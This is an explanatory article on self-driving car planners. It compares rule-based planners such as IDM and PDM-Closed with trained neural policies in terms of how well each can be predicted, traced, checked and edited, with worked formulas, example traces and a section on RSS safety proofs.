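# Rule-based driving planners and trained driving policies: which can be inspected and audited, and at what cost

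## How driving planners work, and what it means to audit one

A self-driving car's planner is the part of its software that turns a description of the surrounding traffic into a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Engineers build planners in two main ways. They can write a rule-based (or symbolic) planner, whose decision logic consists of explicit rules, formulas, search procedures or program code over named quantities such as the gap to the car ahead. Or they can produce a trained policy by fitting a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, to driving data or simulated experience.

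Rule-based planners dominated the field for more than two decades. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the shift toward trained networks to 2024 and 2025. Its leading example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++ with a single network. The shift matters to anyone who has to inspect a car's decisions, such as an engineer investigating a near miss or a regulator considering approval.

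### One street scene, from sensors to steering

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a street with one lane in each direction. A car 16 metres ahead is travelling at 8 metres per second. A delivery van is parked in the lane 60 metres ahead of the self-driving car, and an oncoming car will reach the van in about 7 seconds. To pass the van, the self-driving car has to use part of the oncoming lane.

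In the classical design, called the modular stack, separate programs handle this scene one after another. Perception turns camera, radar and laser (lidar) measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Localisation places the self-driving car on a map. Prediction forecasts each object's movement over the next several seconds. Here it would forecast that the slower car will brake for the van, and that the oncoming car will reach the van at about the same time as the self-driving car. Planning then chooses a trajectory, a series of positions with times. In a sensible one, the self-driving car slows down behind the slower car, waits for the oncoming car to pass and then goes around the van. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez say this division makes debugging simpler, because engineers can improve or replace one program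 at a time.

A modular driving system can include learned components, so it is not necessarily rule-based, though the literature often conflates the two. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues observe in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that machine learning had already replaced handcrafted methods in perception and prediction, while planning lagged behind. A rule-based planner therefore usually gets its list of objects from neural networks, and readable planning logic does not help if a van is missing from that list.

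An end-to-end model combines the steps in one network, which takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or control commands. Training adjusts the whole network to improve the final driving. The network need not produce a separate list of detected objects, but many current systems still produce intermediate outputs of this kind. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end if its training aims at the final action or plan, even if it also produces object lists, lane maps or grids of occupied space. An inspector can examine these outputs, but a correct map in the middle of the network does not guarantee a safe action at the end.

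A trained policy can also replace just the planner. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) gave its network a top-down drawing of the road, with other vehicles as boxes, and passed the network's trajectory to an ordinary controller. Comparing a rule-based planner with an end-to-end model therefore changes both the planning logic and the form of its input.

### How a policy gets its weights

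Imitation learning starts from recordings of human drivers. Each training example pairs a scene with the path the human took. The network computes its own path for that scene, and a formula, the loss, measures how far this path lies from the human's. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is one weight, L is the loss over a batch of examples, and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step over all the recordings, usually many times.

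Bansal and colleagues at Waymo trained a network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that pure imitation was not enough. On a narrow street with a parked vehicle, the network got stuck behind the vehicle or hit it, even where there was room to pass. Small errors accumulate under pure imitation. A car that drifts half a metre off the human's line enters situations that are rare in the recordings, makes a larger error there, and drifts further. The team then shifted recorded paths by up to half a metre, so that the training data included recoveries, and added a loss term that penalised overlap with other objects.

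They also described a subtler failure, which arose because their network received the car's own recent motion as an input. In the recordings, a car about to halt at a stop sign is usually slowing already, so a network can achieve a low loss by continuing the deceleration and ignoring the sign. When the network drives by itself, no human has begun braking, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues countered this by hiding the motion history in half of the examples. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) still names this "copycat problem" as one of two key challenges in training driving policies. This matters to an auditor because a policy can closely match human driving on recorded data for the wrong reason.

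Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy drives, a reward formula grades the outcome, and training shifts the weights toward behaviour that earned more. The method needs far more driving than anyone could safely gather on real roads, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out, so it takes place in simulators. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used a reward that fits on one line:

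reward = (route completed in this time step) × (product of penalty factors) − (terminal penalty)

Each penalty factor lies between 0 and 1 and drops below 1 when the car breaks a soft constraint such as the speed limit. Colliding or running a red light ends the episode and subtracts an extra point. The team trained with this reward on 300 million samples in one simulator and 500 million in another.

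The reward formula is this simple because more complex ones had created loopholes. An earlier version rewarded the car at every moment for matching the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies therefore learned to wait through the green light and get the same reward at the next red. The formula was easy to read, but the behaviour it produced was not obvious from reading it.

Developers often combine imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence in which developers first use imitation to train a competent baseline policy, then use reinforcement learning to improve it on rare and dangerous cases.

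Neither method assigns a particular function to any single weight. The loss and the reward measure only the driving, and training adjusts the weights together, so what the network has learned about parked vans may be spread across many of them, mixed with what it has learned about kerbs and stop lines. An engineer can print every weight and still not find the number that sets the following distance. KE:SAI's policy, small by current standards, has 68 million weights and trains in less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion, which the company compresses to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to Nikkei Business Special's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026). Patterns of activity inside a network may still carry meaning that researchers can recover, but only by experiment.

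### Rules, formulas and small languages

The simplest rule-based planner in wide use rests on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. In the version that Karnchanachari and colleagues tested, a search over the map finds a route along lane centre lines, and the formula sets the acceleration:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

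The car's speed is v, its desired speed is v₀, the gap to the car ahead is s, and the speed difference between the two cars is Δv. The designer sets a minimum gap s₀, a time gap T, a normal acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. With s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and v₀ = 14 m/s, we can work through the street scene. There, v is 10 m/s, s is 16 m and Δv is 2 m/s, so the desired gap s\* is 2 + 15 + 5 = 22 m. A reader with a pocket calculator can then work out the planner's acceleration as 1 − 0.26 − 1.89, or about −1.15 m/s², which is moderate braking.

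This planner's path never leaves the centre line, so if a van blocks the lane, the car stops behind it and stays there. For the car to get past the van, someone has to write a rule for passing.

Such rules can be written in a general-purpose programming language or in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language restricted to the operations that one task needs. A DSL for driving might offer only distances, time gaps and a few manoeuvres. The five-line program below is written in an invented DSL. The computer checks the lines from the top and carries out the first one whose condition holds.

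```
1  if parked vehicle within 40 m and oncoming car within 8 s:  stop 5 m before parked vehicle
2  if parked vehicle within 40 m:                              pass it at 20 km/h, 1 m clear
3  if gap to car ahead under 2 s:                              keep lane, match its speed
4  if traffic light ahead is red:                              keep lane, stop at line
5  otherwise:                                                  keep lane, drive at speed limit
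```

At the start of the street scene, the van is 60 metres away and the gap to the slower car is 1.6 seconds, so line 3 applies and the car slows. Once the van is within 40 metres, line 1 applies until the oncoming car has passed, and then line 2 applies. The program also has a serious fault, which a patient reader can find without running it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Two kinds of test measure how well a planner drives, and they can rank the same planners in opposite orders. An open-loop test plays back a recorded human drive and measures how far the planner's output differs from what the human did, but the planner never moves the car. A closed-loop test is a simulation in which the car follows the planner's output, so a bad decision changes the scene the planner faces next and may make it harder. The other vehicles in the simulation either repeat their recorded movements or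 react to the car.

Karnchanachari and colleagues ran both on nuPlan, their benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. UrbanDriver, a policy they trained by imitation, scored 0.90 in the open-loop test against 0.30 for the IDM planner. In closed-loop simulation with reacting traffic, IDM scored higher, with 0.76 against 0.67 for UrbanDriver. Part of IDM's lead may come from the simulated traffic, which followed the same IDM formula. Guan and colleagues give more general reasons why the two tests disagree. Open-loop testing examines a policy only in situations that a human driver got into, and it counts a safe alternative, such as waiting a little longer behind the van, as an error.

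The closed-loop ranking is also out of date. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports a planner that was trained by reinforcement learning in simulations rebuilt from driving logs and that searches over possible actions while it drives. It averages 93.57 out of 100 across several sets of nuPlan scenarios, which is higher than the score for replaying the human drivers' trajectories.

### The claim, and four tasks in place of one word

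Papers throughout this literature claim that written driving logic is easier to inspect and audit. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) calls rule-based planners predictable and explainable and says that learned ones are less transparent. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) calls rule-based systems "interpretable but not scalable". *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) says that engineers can trace a malfunction in a modular system to a module, whereas an end-to-end model hides the cause of a bad decision. Guan and colleagues make the narrower claim that some learned systems can be interpreted, but that failures are hard to localise when the entire stack is trained jointly.

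All four works state the claim as background, and none of them tests it. Kapse's version is also about modules rather than rules, and a module can itself be a neural network. Most of the four also describe a drawback of rules. Jaeger and colleagues are the most direct, writing that complex situations need their own special rules and that this approach is unlikely to extend to the long tail, the many rare situations that no designer has listed.

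Much of the difficulty comes from the word "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) showed that researchers used it for several different properties and urged anyone claiming interpretability to define the term first. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still finds the concept ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's distinctions. Lipton separated three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably converges to a single solution. Lipton treated post-hoc explanations as a separate category because they are produced after the fact and don't reveal the model's mechanism.

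An auditor of a driving planner has four tasks: predicting what the planner will do, tracing why it did something, checking whether a property holds across many cases, and changing one behaviour without disturbing others.

Predicting means answering a question such as "will the car wait behind the van or pull out?" before the car acts. Lipton calls this simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it for mathematical formulas by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Anyone can pass such a test on the five-line program, but Lipton warned against generalising from cases like that, because a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguished a model's size from the amount of calculation behind one answer, which matters for driving. PDM-Closed, a well-known rule-based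 planner, simulates and scores 15 candidate trajectories for each decision, and although each step is simple, nobody could do them all in their head.

Suppose instead that the car has already pulled out and forced the oncoming driver to brake. Tracing means finding out why. From a log of the five-line program, an investigator could see that line 2 applied because the oncoming car's estimated arrival time was 8.3 seconds, just over the threshold. The investigator can then check whether the threshold was too low or the estimate was wrong and, if the estimate was wrong, look for the cause in perception. Decomposability makes this possible, since each quantity in the log has a meaning of its own.

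With a trained policy, the investigator often has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful, meaning that it may not identify what actually caused the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and its user cannot tell when. Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs can attribute them to the wrong causes. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race, a separate explanation could match the predictions by using race, which the model never used. Rudin also criticizes saliency maps, which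 highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. In her illustration, the highlighted regions look essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Similarly, a highlighted patch over the parked van would fit both a plan to pass it and a plan to stop behind it.

Checking means determining whether a property holds across many cases, for instance that the car never drives into the vehicle ahead. The five-line program fails this check. When the slower car also halts for the oncoming traffic, it stands just short of the van. Line 1 applies, so the self-driving car aims to stop 5 metres before the van, where the slower car is already standing. Line 3, the only line that takes the car ahead into account, does not run. A reader can establish this from the program's text alone, for every speed and distance at which line 1 applies.

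Auditors can also test any planner from the outside by running it through many cases and recording violations. Smirnova and colleagues wrote automatic checkers for the rules behind 34 traffic signs and ran 17 planners in closed-loop simulation. Planners without explicit sign rules, including IDM and trained policies, obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9 to 9.0 percent of cases. IDM's readable formula did not make it obey signs, but an auditor can easily see that the formula has no term for them.

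If an engineer made the obvious fix to the five-line program and moved line 3 to the top, a self-driving car that follows the slower car closely around the van would keep its lane, match the other car's speed and hit the van. A better fix takes the path from line 2 and the lowest speed that any matching line allows. Changing deserves to be a task of its own because a rule is quick to edit, but the edit can cause errors in other situations. The advantage of written logic is that an engineer can work out which situations an edit affects.

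Engineers usually change a trained policy's behaviour by training it further. Smirnova and colleagues fine-tuned the PlanT-2 network on trajectories from rule-abiding expert planners, and its rate of obeying the sign and reaching its destination rose from 5.9 to 72.3 percent. Engineers can't tell from the new weights which other behaviour has changed, so they have to test for side effects.

Rudin's remedy for these problems is to use models that are transparent from the start. She reports that this need not reduce accuracy, since simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and have meaningful features. That condition suits a planner that works from a list of objects and speeds. It suits an end-to-end model much less, since camera pixels are not meaningful features, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Her cases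 also come mainly from criminal justice, medicine and the power grid, where a model typically makes one prediction about one case, whereas a driving decision changes the scene in which the next decision is made. Lipton, by contrast, cautions against giving up predictive power for transparency without a good reason. Driving performance has to be measured to find out whether transparent planning reduces it.

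Success at one of the four tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A planner can keep an excellent record of its reasons and still take too much work to predict. A computer can prove a property of a program even when no person could follow the program. A formula that is clear to its author can mislead other readers, a problem examined in studies with human participants. A single verdict on whether rules or networks are "interpretable" would be misleading because it would obscure these differences.

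A close analysis of PDM-Closed provides evidence on tracing, and formal proofs provide evidence on checking. Experiments with driving policies written as programs also cover changing, and studies of human readers test prediction. Benchmarks measure how much driving performance each approach gives up. Research on the internals of trained networks and on hybrid planners shows how much the gap between rule-based planners and trained policies can be narrowed, and crash investigations record what auditors needed after a failure.

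## How a rule-based planner records the reasons for a decision

The argument for written driving logic has four premises. First, the quantities in the program have names that people already use, such as gap and speed limit. Second, the computer executes the same lines that the auditor reads, so the auditor sees the logic that produced a decision, not a separate explanation that could be wrong. Third, edits have local effects, so an engineer can change how the car follows others without changing how it turns. Fourth, the whole program is small enough to read.

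*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest form of the premise about mechanism, describing the internal records of rule-based planners as causally responsible for the chosen motion, "not post-hoc reconstructions". This premise and the others can be tested on IDM and PDM-Closed, two planners whose formulas and constants are published. PDM-Closed is the rule-based core of the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

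### Taking a braking decision apart

This is the IDM formula from the street scene, with the normal acceleration now written as a_max:

a = a_max · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a_max·b))

The 1 stands for full acceleration on an empty road. The second term cancels the 1 as the car reaches its desired speed, and the third reduces the acceleration further as the gap shrinks.

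Suppose a car with a desired speed of 15 m/s is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind a vehicle moving at 5 m/s. The closing speed Δv is 5 m/s. With s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a_max = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s², the desired gap is 2 + 15 + 20.4 = 37.4 m. The acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 3.50, or about −2.7 m/s², which is firm braking.

To find out why the car brakes, an auditor can change one input and repeat the calculation. With the closing speed Δv set to 0, the desired gap shrinks to 17 m and the acceleration becomes 1 − 0.20 − 0.72, or about +0.1 m/s². The car would have accelerated gently at the same speed and gap, so the closing speed is the reason for the braking. The auditor needs no separate explanation tool, because the planner uses this same formula to set the acceleration.

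The answer depends on which input the auditor changes. If the closing speed stays at 5 m/s and the gap grows to 40 m, the acceleration is about −0.07 m/s², which is almost no braking, so the short gap is also a reason. The auditor can use the formula to answer any what-if question exactly, but has to decide which questions are worth asking.

IDM is small enough to read, but some of its consequences are easy to miss. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021), which appeared two decades after the formula, shows that IDM can produce negative speeds. If the minimum gap s₀ is 2 metres, a stationary car 1 metre behind another gets an acceleration of 1 − 0 − 4 = −3 m/s², so it would start to reverse. In some such cases the speed grows without limit and the equation stops having a solution after a finite time. A programmer who notices the problem can prevent it with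 an extra condition.

### How PDM-Closed chooses a trajectory

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents PDM-Closed, a planner built around IDM. It runs the IDM formula many times with different settings, simulates the results and picks the best one. The constants below come from the paper's supplementary material and from *Predictive Driver Model*, the team's report on the competition.

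1. **Centreline.** A shortest-path search over the lane map finds a sequence of lanes along the route. Their centre line becomes the reference path.
2. **Forecast.** The planner assumes that every moving object will keep its current speed and heading for 8 seconds. It treats a red light on the route as a stationary obstacle.
3. **Proposals.** It combines three paths (the centre line and parallel lines 1 metre to either side) with five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the speed limit). This gives 15 proposals, and IDM works out the speed along each of them for 4 seconds.
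4. **Simulation.** A model of the steering controller and the vehicle computes where the car would actually go, since a controller does not follow a planned path exactly.
5. **Scoring.** Each simulated proposal gets a score between 0 and 1.
6. **Choice.** The planner takes the proposal with the highest score and extends it to 8 seconds.
7. **Emergency brake.** If even this proposal is expected to end in a collision within 2 seconds, the planner replaces it with emergency braking.

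The scoring rule closely follows the one that nuPlan uses to grade planners:

score = (collision × road area × direction) × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

The three factors in the first bracket act as gates. If the car would be at fault for hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle, the proposal's collision factor is 0, and so is its total score. Leaving the drivable area also gives a factor of 0, and driving into oncoming traffic gives 0 or ½, depending on how far the car goes. In the second bracket, the time-to-collision term is 1 unless the car would hit something within 0.95 seconds by continuing at its current speed and heading. Comfort is 1 if acceleration and similar quantities stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise. Progress is the distance the car covers, divided by the distance covered by the fastest proposal that passes all three gates.

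### What an execution trace contains

An execution trace records one such decision. Gao and colleagues added logging code to IDM, PDM-Closed and a third planner so that they could train a driving network on the traces. The code doesn't change how the planners compute trajectories. In one IDM trace, a car with a target speed of 10 m/s approaches a red light at 4.34 m/s. The first entry shows that the light is 11.6 metres away, the required gap is 12.9 metres and the car decelerates at 0.28 m/s².

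Anyone can check this entry against the IDM formula. Dauner and colleagues list the constants as s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, a_max = 1 m/s² and b = 3 m/s². With these values, the desired gap is 1 + 6.5 + 5.4 = 12.9 m and the acceleration is 1 − 0.035 − 1.246 = −0.28 m/s², which both match the trace. An auditor therefore doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the logging code, but there is no comparable way to check a written explanation of a neural network's decision.

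A PDM-Closed trace records the proposals, the outcome of each safety test, the progress and comfort scores, the chosen proposal, and whether the emergency brake took over. The table below shows part of an invented trace. A car is travelling at 8 m/s on a street with a 10 m/s limit, and a parked vehicle sticks out into the right side of the lane. The distances are made up, but the scores follow the published rule.

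| Path | Target speed | Distance in 4 s | Gates | Time to collision | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m left | 10 m/s | 38 m | pass | fail | pass | 0.58 |
| 1 m left | 8 m/s | 32 m | pass | pass | pass | **0.93** |
| Centre | 10 m/s | 19 m | pass | pass | pass | 0.79 |
| Centre | 2 m/s | 14 m | pass | pass | pass | 0.74 |
| 1 m right | 10 m/s | 19 m | fail (leaves road) | pass | pass | 0.00 |

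The car moves 1 metre to the left and passes the parked vehicle at 8 m/s. An investigator can see why it did not go faster or wait. At 10 m/s, it would have come within 0.95 seconds of the parked vehicle's corner before it had finished moving over. On the centre line, IDM would have stopped it behind the parked vehicle, and the lost progress would have lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.79.

A raw trace is less tidy than this table. Gao and colleagues found that raw records mixed the evidence behind a decision with loop counters, temporary buffers and other programming by-products. They reduced each record to four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. This makes the trace readable, but somebody has to decide what to leave out, and an auditor may need one of the discarded details. Gao and colleagues also warn that "readable reasoning does not guarantee correct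 behavior".

The trace is much shorter than the computation behind it. The planner simulates 15 proposals over 40 time steps each, which gives 600 car positions, and it accounts for up to 135 nearby objects. One decision can therefore involve 81,000 pairs of car position and object. The supplement still describes the complete procedure in about a page.

### Finding the object that mattered

A crash investigator will often want to know which road user caused a manoeuvre. This is easy to determine for IDM, which responds only to the vehicle or obstacle directly ahead, but not for PDM-Closed. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that saves computation by examining only the parts of a camera image that could affect the planner's decision. The paper could not derive these parts from PDM-Closed's scoring rule. The collision and time-to-collision terms each depend on the worst object,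 but the rule combines them with other terms by multiplication and addition, and the objects also change the proposals.

The method tests the planner by placing a hypothetical object in each cell of a grid and marking the cell as sensitive if the planned trajectory moves by more than 0.5 metres. It also removes real objects one at a time to find which removals change the plan. With these two procedures, the resulting plan stayed within 0.5 metres of the reference plan in 97.2 percent of 12,146 scenes.

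Removing objects one at a time does not always reveal the cause of a decision. If two pedestrians cross side by side, the car still stops when either one is removed, so neither appears to matter. Researchers who study neural networks have the same problem. An auditor of PDM-Closed has an advantage over them because every intermediate score is available after each removal. However, the record does not identify the decisive object, even though every quantity in the planner is named.

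### Papers, code and the running program

The code that the computer runs can differ from the paper that most readers start with, in ways that affect how the car drives. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) examines why PDM-Closed never recovers when something blocks its path, and traces the problem to one line in the official code that creates new reference paths only in the first time step of a drive. Above that line, the programmers left the comment "TODO: Find additional conditions to trigger re-planning". Someone who had read only the list of steps above could reasonably assume that the planner searches for a path before every decision.

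The published formula also omits part of the mechanism. In the slowest proposal in the table, the target speed is 2 m/s and the car is moving at 8 m/s. PDM-Closed uses an exponent of 10 instead of IDM's usual 4, so the speed term is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the formula gives a deceleration of more than a million metres per second squared. The running program must therefore limit braking somewhere outside the formula. The equation does not cap braking at b, although the supplement calls b the "maximum deceleration". In the first worked example, b was 1.5 m/s² and the car braked at 2.7 m/s².

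Where the record has gaps, an auditor who has a rule-based planner's code can look for the line responsible for a decision, whereas a trained policy has no such line. The competition version of Dauner and colleagues' planner, for example, worked out whether it was in an open-loop or a closed-loop test by checking whether the car had moved as its last plan predicted. To save computing time, it ran its rule-based part only in closed-loop tests. Dauner and colleagues disclosed this and left it out of the final version. An auditor would want to know if a planner behaves differently under test, and could have found this check in the code even if they had not disclosed it.

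### Edits with distant effects

Ghosh and colleagues also edited PDM-Closed, so their work tests the premise that edits stay local. Their version, RAD, searches for new paths at every time step and adds paths along neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones. It adds typical human trajectories to the proposals and rewards getting closer to the destination. When something blocks the way, it also relaxes the penalties for leaving the road area or driving on the wrong side, because the strict penalties had ruled out some necessary evasive manoeuvres.

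These edits raised the score on a set of difficult scenarios from 75.19 to 80.53. On ordinary driving, the score went from 92.12 to 92.31, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the edits did no harm there. But another table in the same paper lists the original planner's score on ordinary driving as 93.20, which would make the change a small loss. Either way, an average over many scenarios cannot show that individual decisions stayed the same.

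The scoring rule gives a reason to doubt that they did. It measures progress relative to the fastest proposal that passes the gates, so a new proposal can change the scores of all the others. Suppose that proposal A covers 16 metres and passes every test, while B covers 30 metres and fails only on comfort. A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.83, so the car follows B. An engineer then adds a path that produces a third proposal, C, which covers 40 metres and passes the gates but fails the time-to-collision test. C scores only 0.58, so the planner rejects it. But because progress is now measured against C, A drops to 0.75 and B to 0.73, and the car follows A even though nobody edited A, B or the scoring rule.

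An engineer who knows about the division can anticipate this effect, and can list every decision where it might occur by running the old and new versions side by side. But when a planner scores competing proposals, the engineer has to look well beyond the edited lines. In a simple rule list, by contrast, an edit matters only where the edited condition holds or an earlier rule no longer applies.

### Numbers that nobody reasoned out

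Much of a planner's behaviour comes from its constants, even when every rule is clear. With PDM-Closed's constants instead of the earlier ones, the car 20 metres behind a slower vehicle brakes at 1.4 m/s² rather than 2.7 m/s². Dauner and colleagues chose higher acceleration values to favour progress, which is at least a reason an auditor can assess.

Other planners have constants with no such reason behind them. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, built sixteen planners from textbook methods and set their cost weights and safety margins by random search. For one benchmark, Look tested values on 120 recorded scenes and scored them by distance from the human driver's path and collision rate. Look then used the same values in a photorealistic simulator, where each drive begins at 1 m/s. The planners using one particular method for choosing speeds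 barely accelerated and completed little of the route. Look attributes this to the tuned weights, and none of these planners has a rule that requires the car to drive so slowly.

Each of these weights still applies to a named cost term, such as comfort or distance from the path, and an engineer can vary one at a time. But the only reason an engineer can give an auditor for a weight's particular value is that it did well on 120 scenes, and the reason for a weight in a neural network is much the same. In this respect, tuned rule-based planners are partly trained, though they have far fewer parameters.

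To save computing time, PDM-Closed considers only the 25 nearest pedestrians and simulates its proposals for only 4 of the 8 seconds it must plan. Ignoring the other pedestrians is probably harmless in most scenes, since closer pedestrians usually matter more, and an auditor who reads the limit knows to test a scene where a pedestrian outside the nearest 25 matters.

### The jaywalker failure

The length of the simulated future mattered when pedestrians stepped into the road. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, tested planners on interPlan, a benchmark of 80 rare situations. In ten of them, pedestrians start to cross as the self-driving car approaches, for example at a bus stop. The designers chose places where a driver could anticipate pedestrians, and timed the crossings so that a planner always had a chance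 to react. PDM-Closed scored 48 out of 100 in these scenarios, and plain IDM scored 66.

Hallgarten, who co-wrote PDM-Closed, and his colleagues called the result surprising because the planner uses IDM to set its speed. They trace the weakness to the planner's short horizon. Unlike IDM, PDM-Closed looks only 2 seconds ahead when it compares speeds. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within this horizon. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed, where IDM would have stopped and let them cross.

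A short planning horizon is dangerous because a fast car needs more distance to stop than the horizon covers. A car at speed v covers 2v metres in 2 seconds and needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, where b is its braking deceleration. If b is 3 m/s², the car can stop within a 2-second horizon only at 12 m/s (43 km/h) or less. A 4-second horizon doubles the limit to 24 m/s. Emergency braking is harder than 3 m/s² and raises both limits, but doubling the horizon still doubles the limit.

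The diagnosis does not fully match the 2023 supplement, which gives 4 seconds as the length of the simulated proposals and mentions 2 seconds only as the threshold for the emergency brake. Either the tested version differed from the published description, or the 2-second threshold had more influence than described. With a rule-based planner, an investigator can find out which by reading the code that ran in the test.

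The horizon is only part of the explanation for the swerve, and the published scoring rule suggests another cause. A proposal that drives past the pedestrians at full speed, 1 metre to the side of the centre line, scores 1.00 if it does not touch them and passes the time-to-collision and comfort tests. If it fails only the comfort test, it scores 0.83, which is still higher than the 0.75 for a proposal that stops for the pedestrians and covers 40 percent of the distance. The time-to-collision test might have prevented the swerve, but it extends the car's current heading in a straight line, so a car already pointing past a pedestrian passes the test. No term in the score rewards keeping a distance from people or slowing down near them. IDM cannot make this error, because it keeps to the centre line and can only brake.

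The forecast may also have contributed. PDM-Closed assumes that objects keep their current speed, so it predicts that a person standing at the kerb will stay there. A longer horizon makes no difference until the person starts moving.

Anyone could have inspected all of these causes and done the arithmetic, because the side paths, weights, forecast and braking threshold had been in print since 2023. Hallgarten and colleagues nevertheless discovered the failure by running the scenarios, and the explanation came afterwards. Someone reading the planner would have found the failure only if they were already thinking about a pedestrian at a bus stop.

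An engineer could add a few lines of code and one new weight to penalize passing close to a pedestrian at speed. But the same weight would also slow the car beside every crowded pavement, and the engineer would need some basis for choosing its value.

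## What can be proved about driving rules, and under which assumptions

Researchers found PDM-Closed's weakness with pedestrians only when they ran the right scenarios. A formal proof doesn't depend on the choice of scenarios, because it shows that a property, such as never hitting the car ahead, holds in every situation allowed by a mathematical model of the car and the traffic around it. If the model matches real driving, no other evidence is as strong for checking a planner.

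Test driving is a poor substitute for proof when failures are rare. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour, and assumes the public would want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that level of safety by test driving, a company would have to cover roughly 30 billion miles and start again after every change to the planning software.

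### A following distance with a proof

The three authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly". The rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum gap to the car ahead:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

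Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max and the rear car keeps accelerating at a for the response time ρ before it brakes at b_min. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

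Suppose the rear car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car at 15 m/s, with a response time ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 14.1, or about 54 m. With a response time of 1 s, the gap rises to about 74 m.

The proof first shows that the gap stays positive until both cars have stopped. While the rear car is slower, the gap grows. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, because the front car brakes harder. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula guarantees that it is positive at both. The second step extends this to a whole trip. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Each such episode begins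 at a safe gap, so no episode or sequence of episodes can end in a collision.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose definitions that let a car consider each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. If they had also required a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the rule to brake for the car in front, and the proof would have to cover all vehicles together.

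The proof is exact, but what it guarantees in practice depends on the constants. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b_max, the guarantee no longer holds. A planner could avoid this by assuming unlimited braking, but it would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". They want regulators to set the constants.

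The choice of constants can determine whether a planner passes. When two cars both travel at 20 m/s, the constants above require a gap of 43 m. An IDM planner with PDM-Closed's settings fails because it follows at about 31 m if its desired speed is much higher than 20 m/s. If b_min is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap is 24 m and the same planner passes. An auditor who receives a proof of RSS compliance should therefore ask for the constants and the reasons for choosing them.

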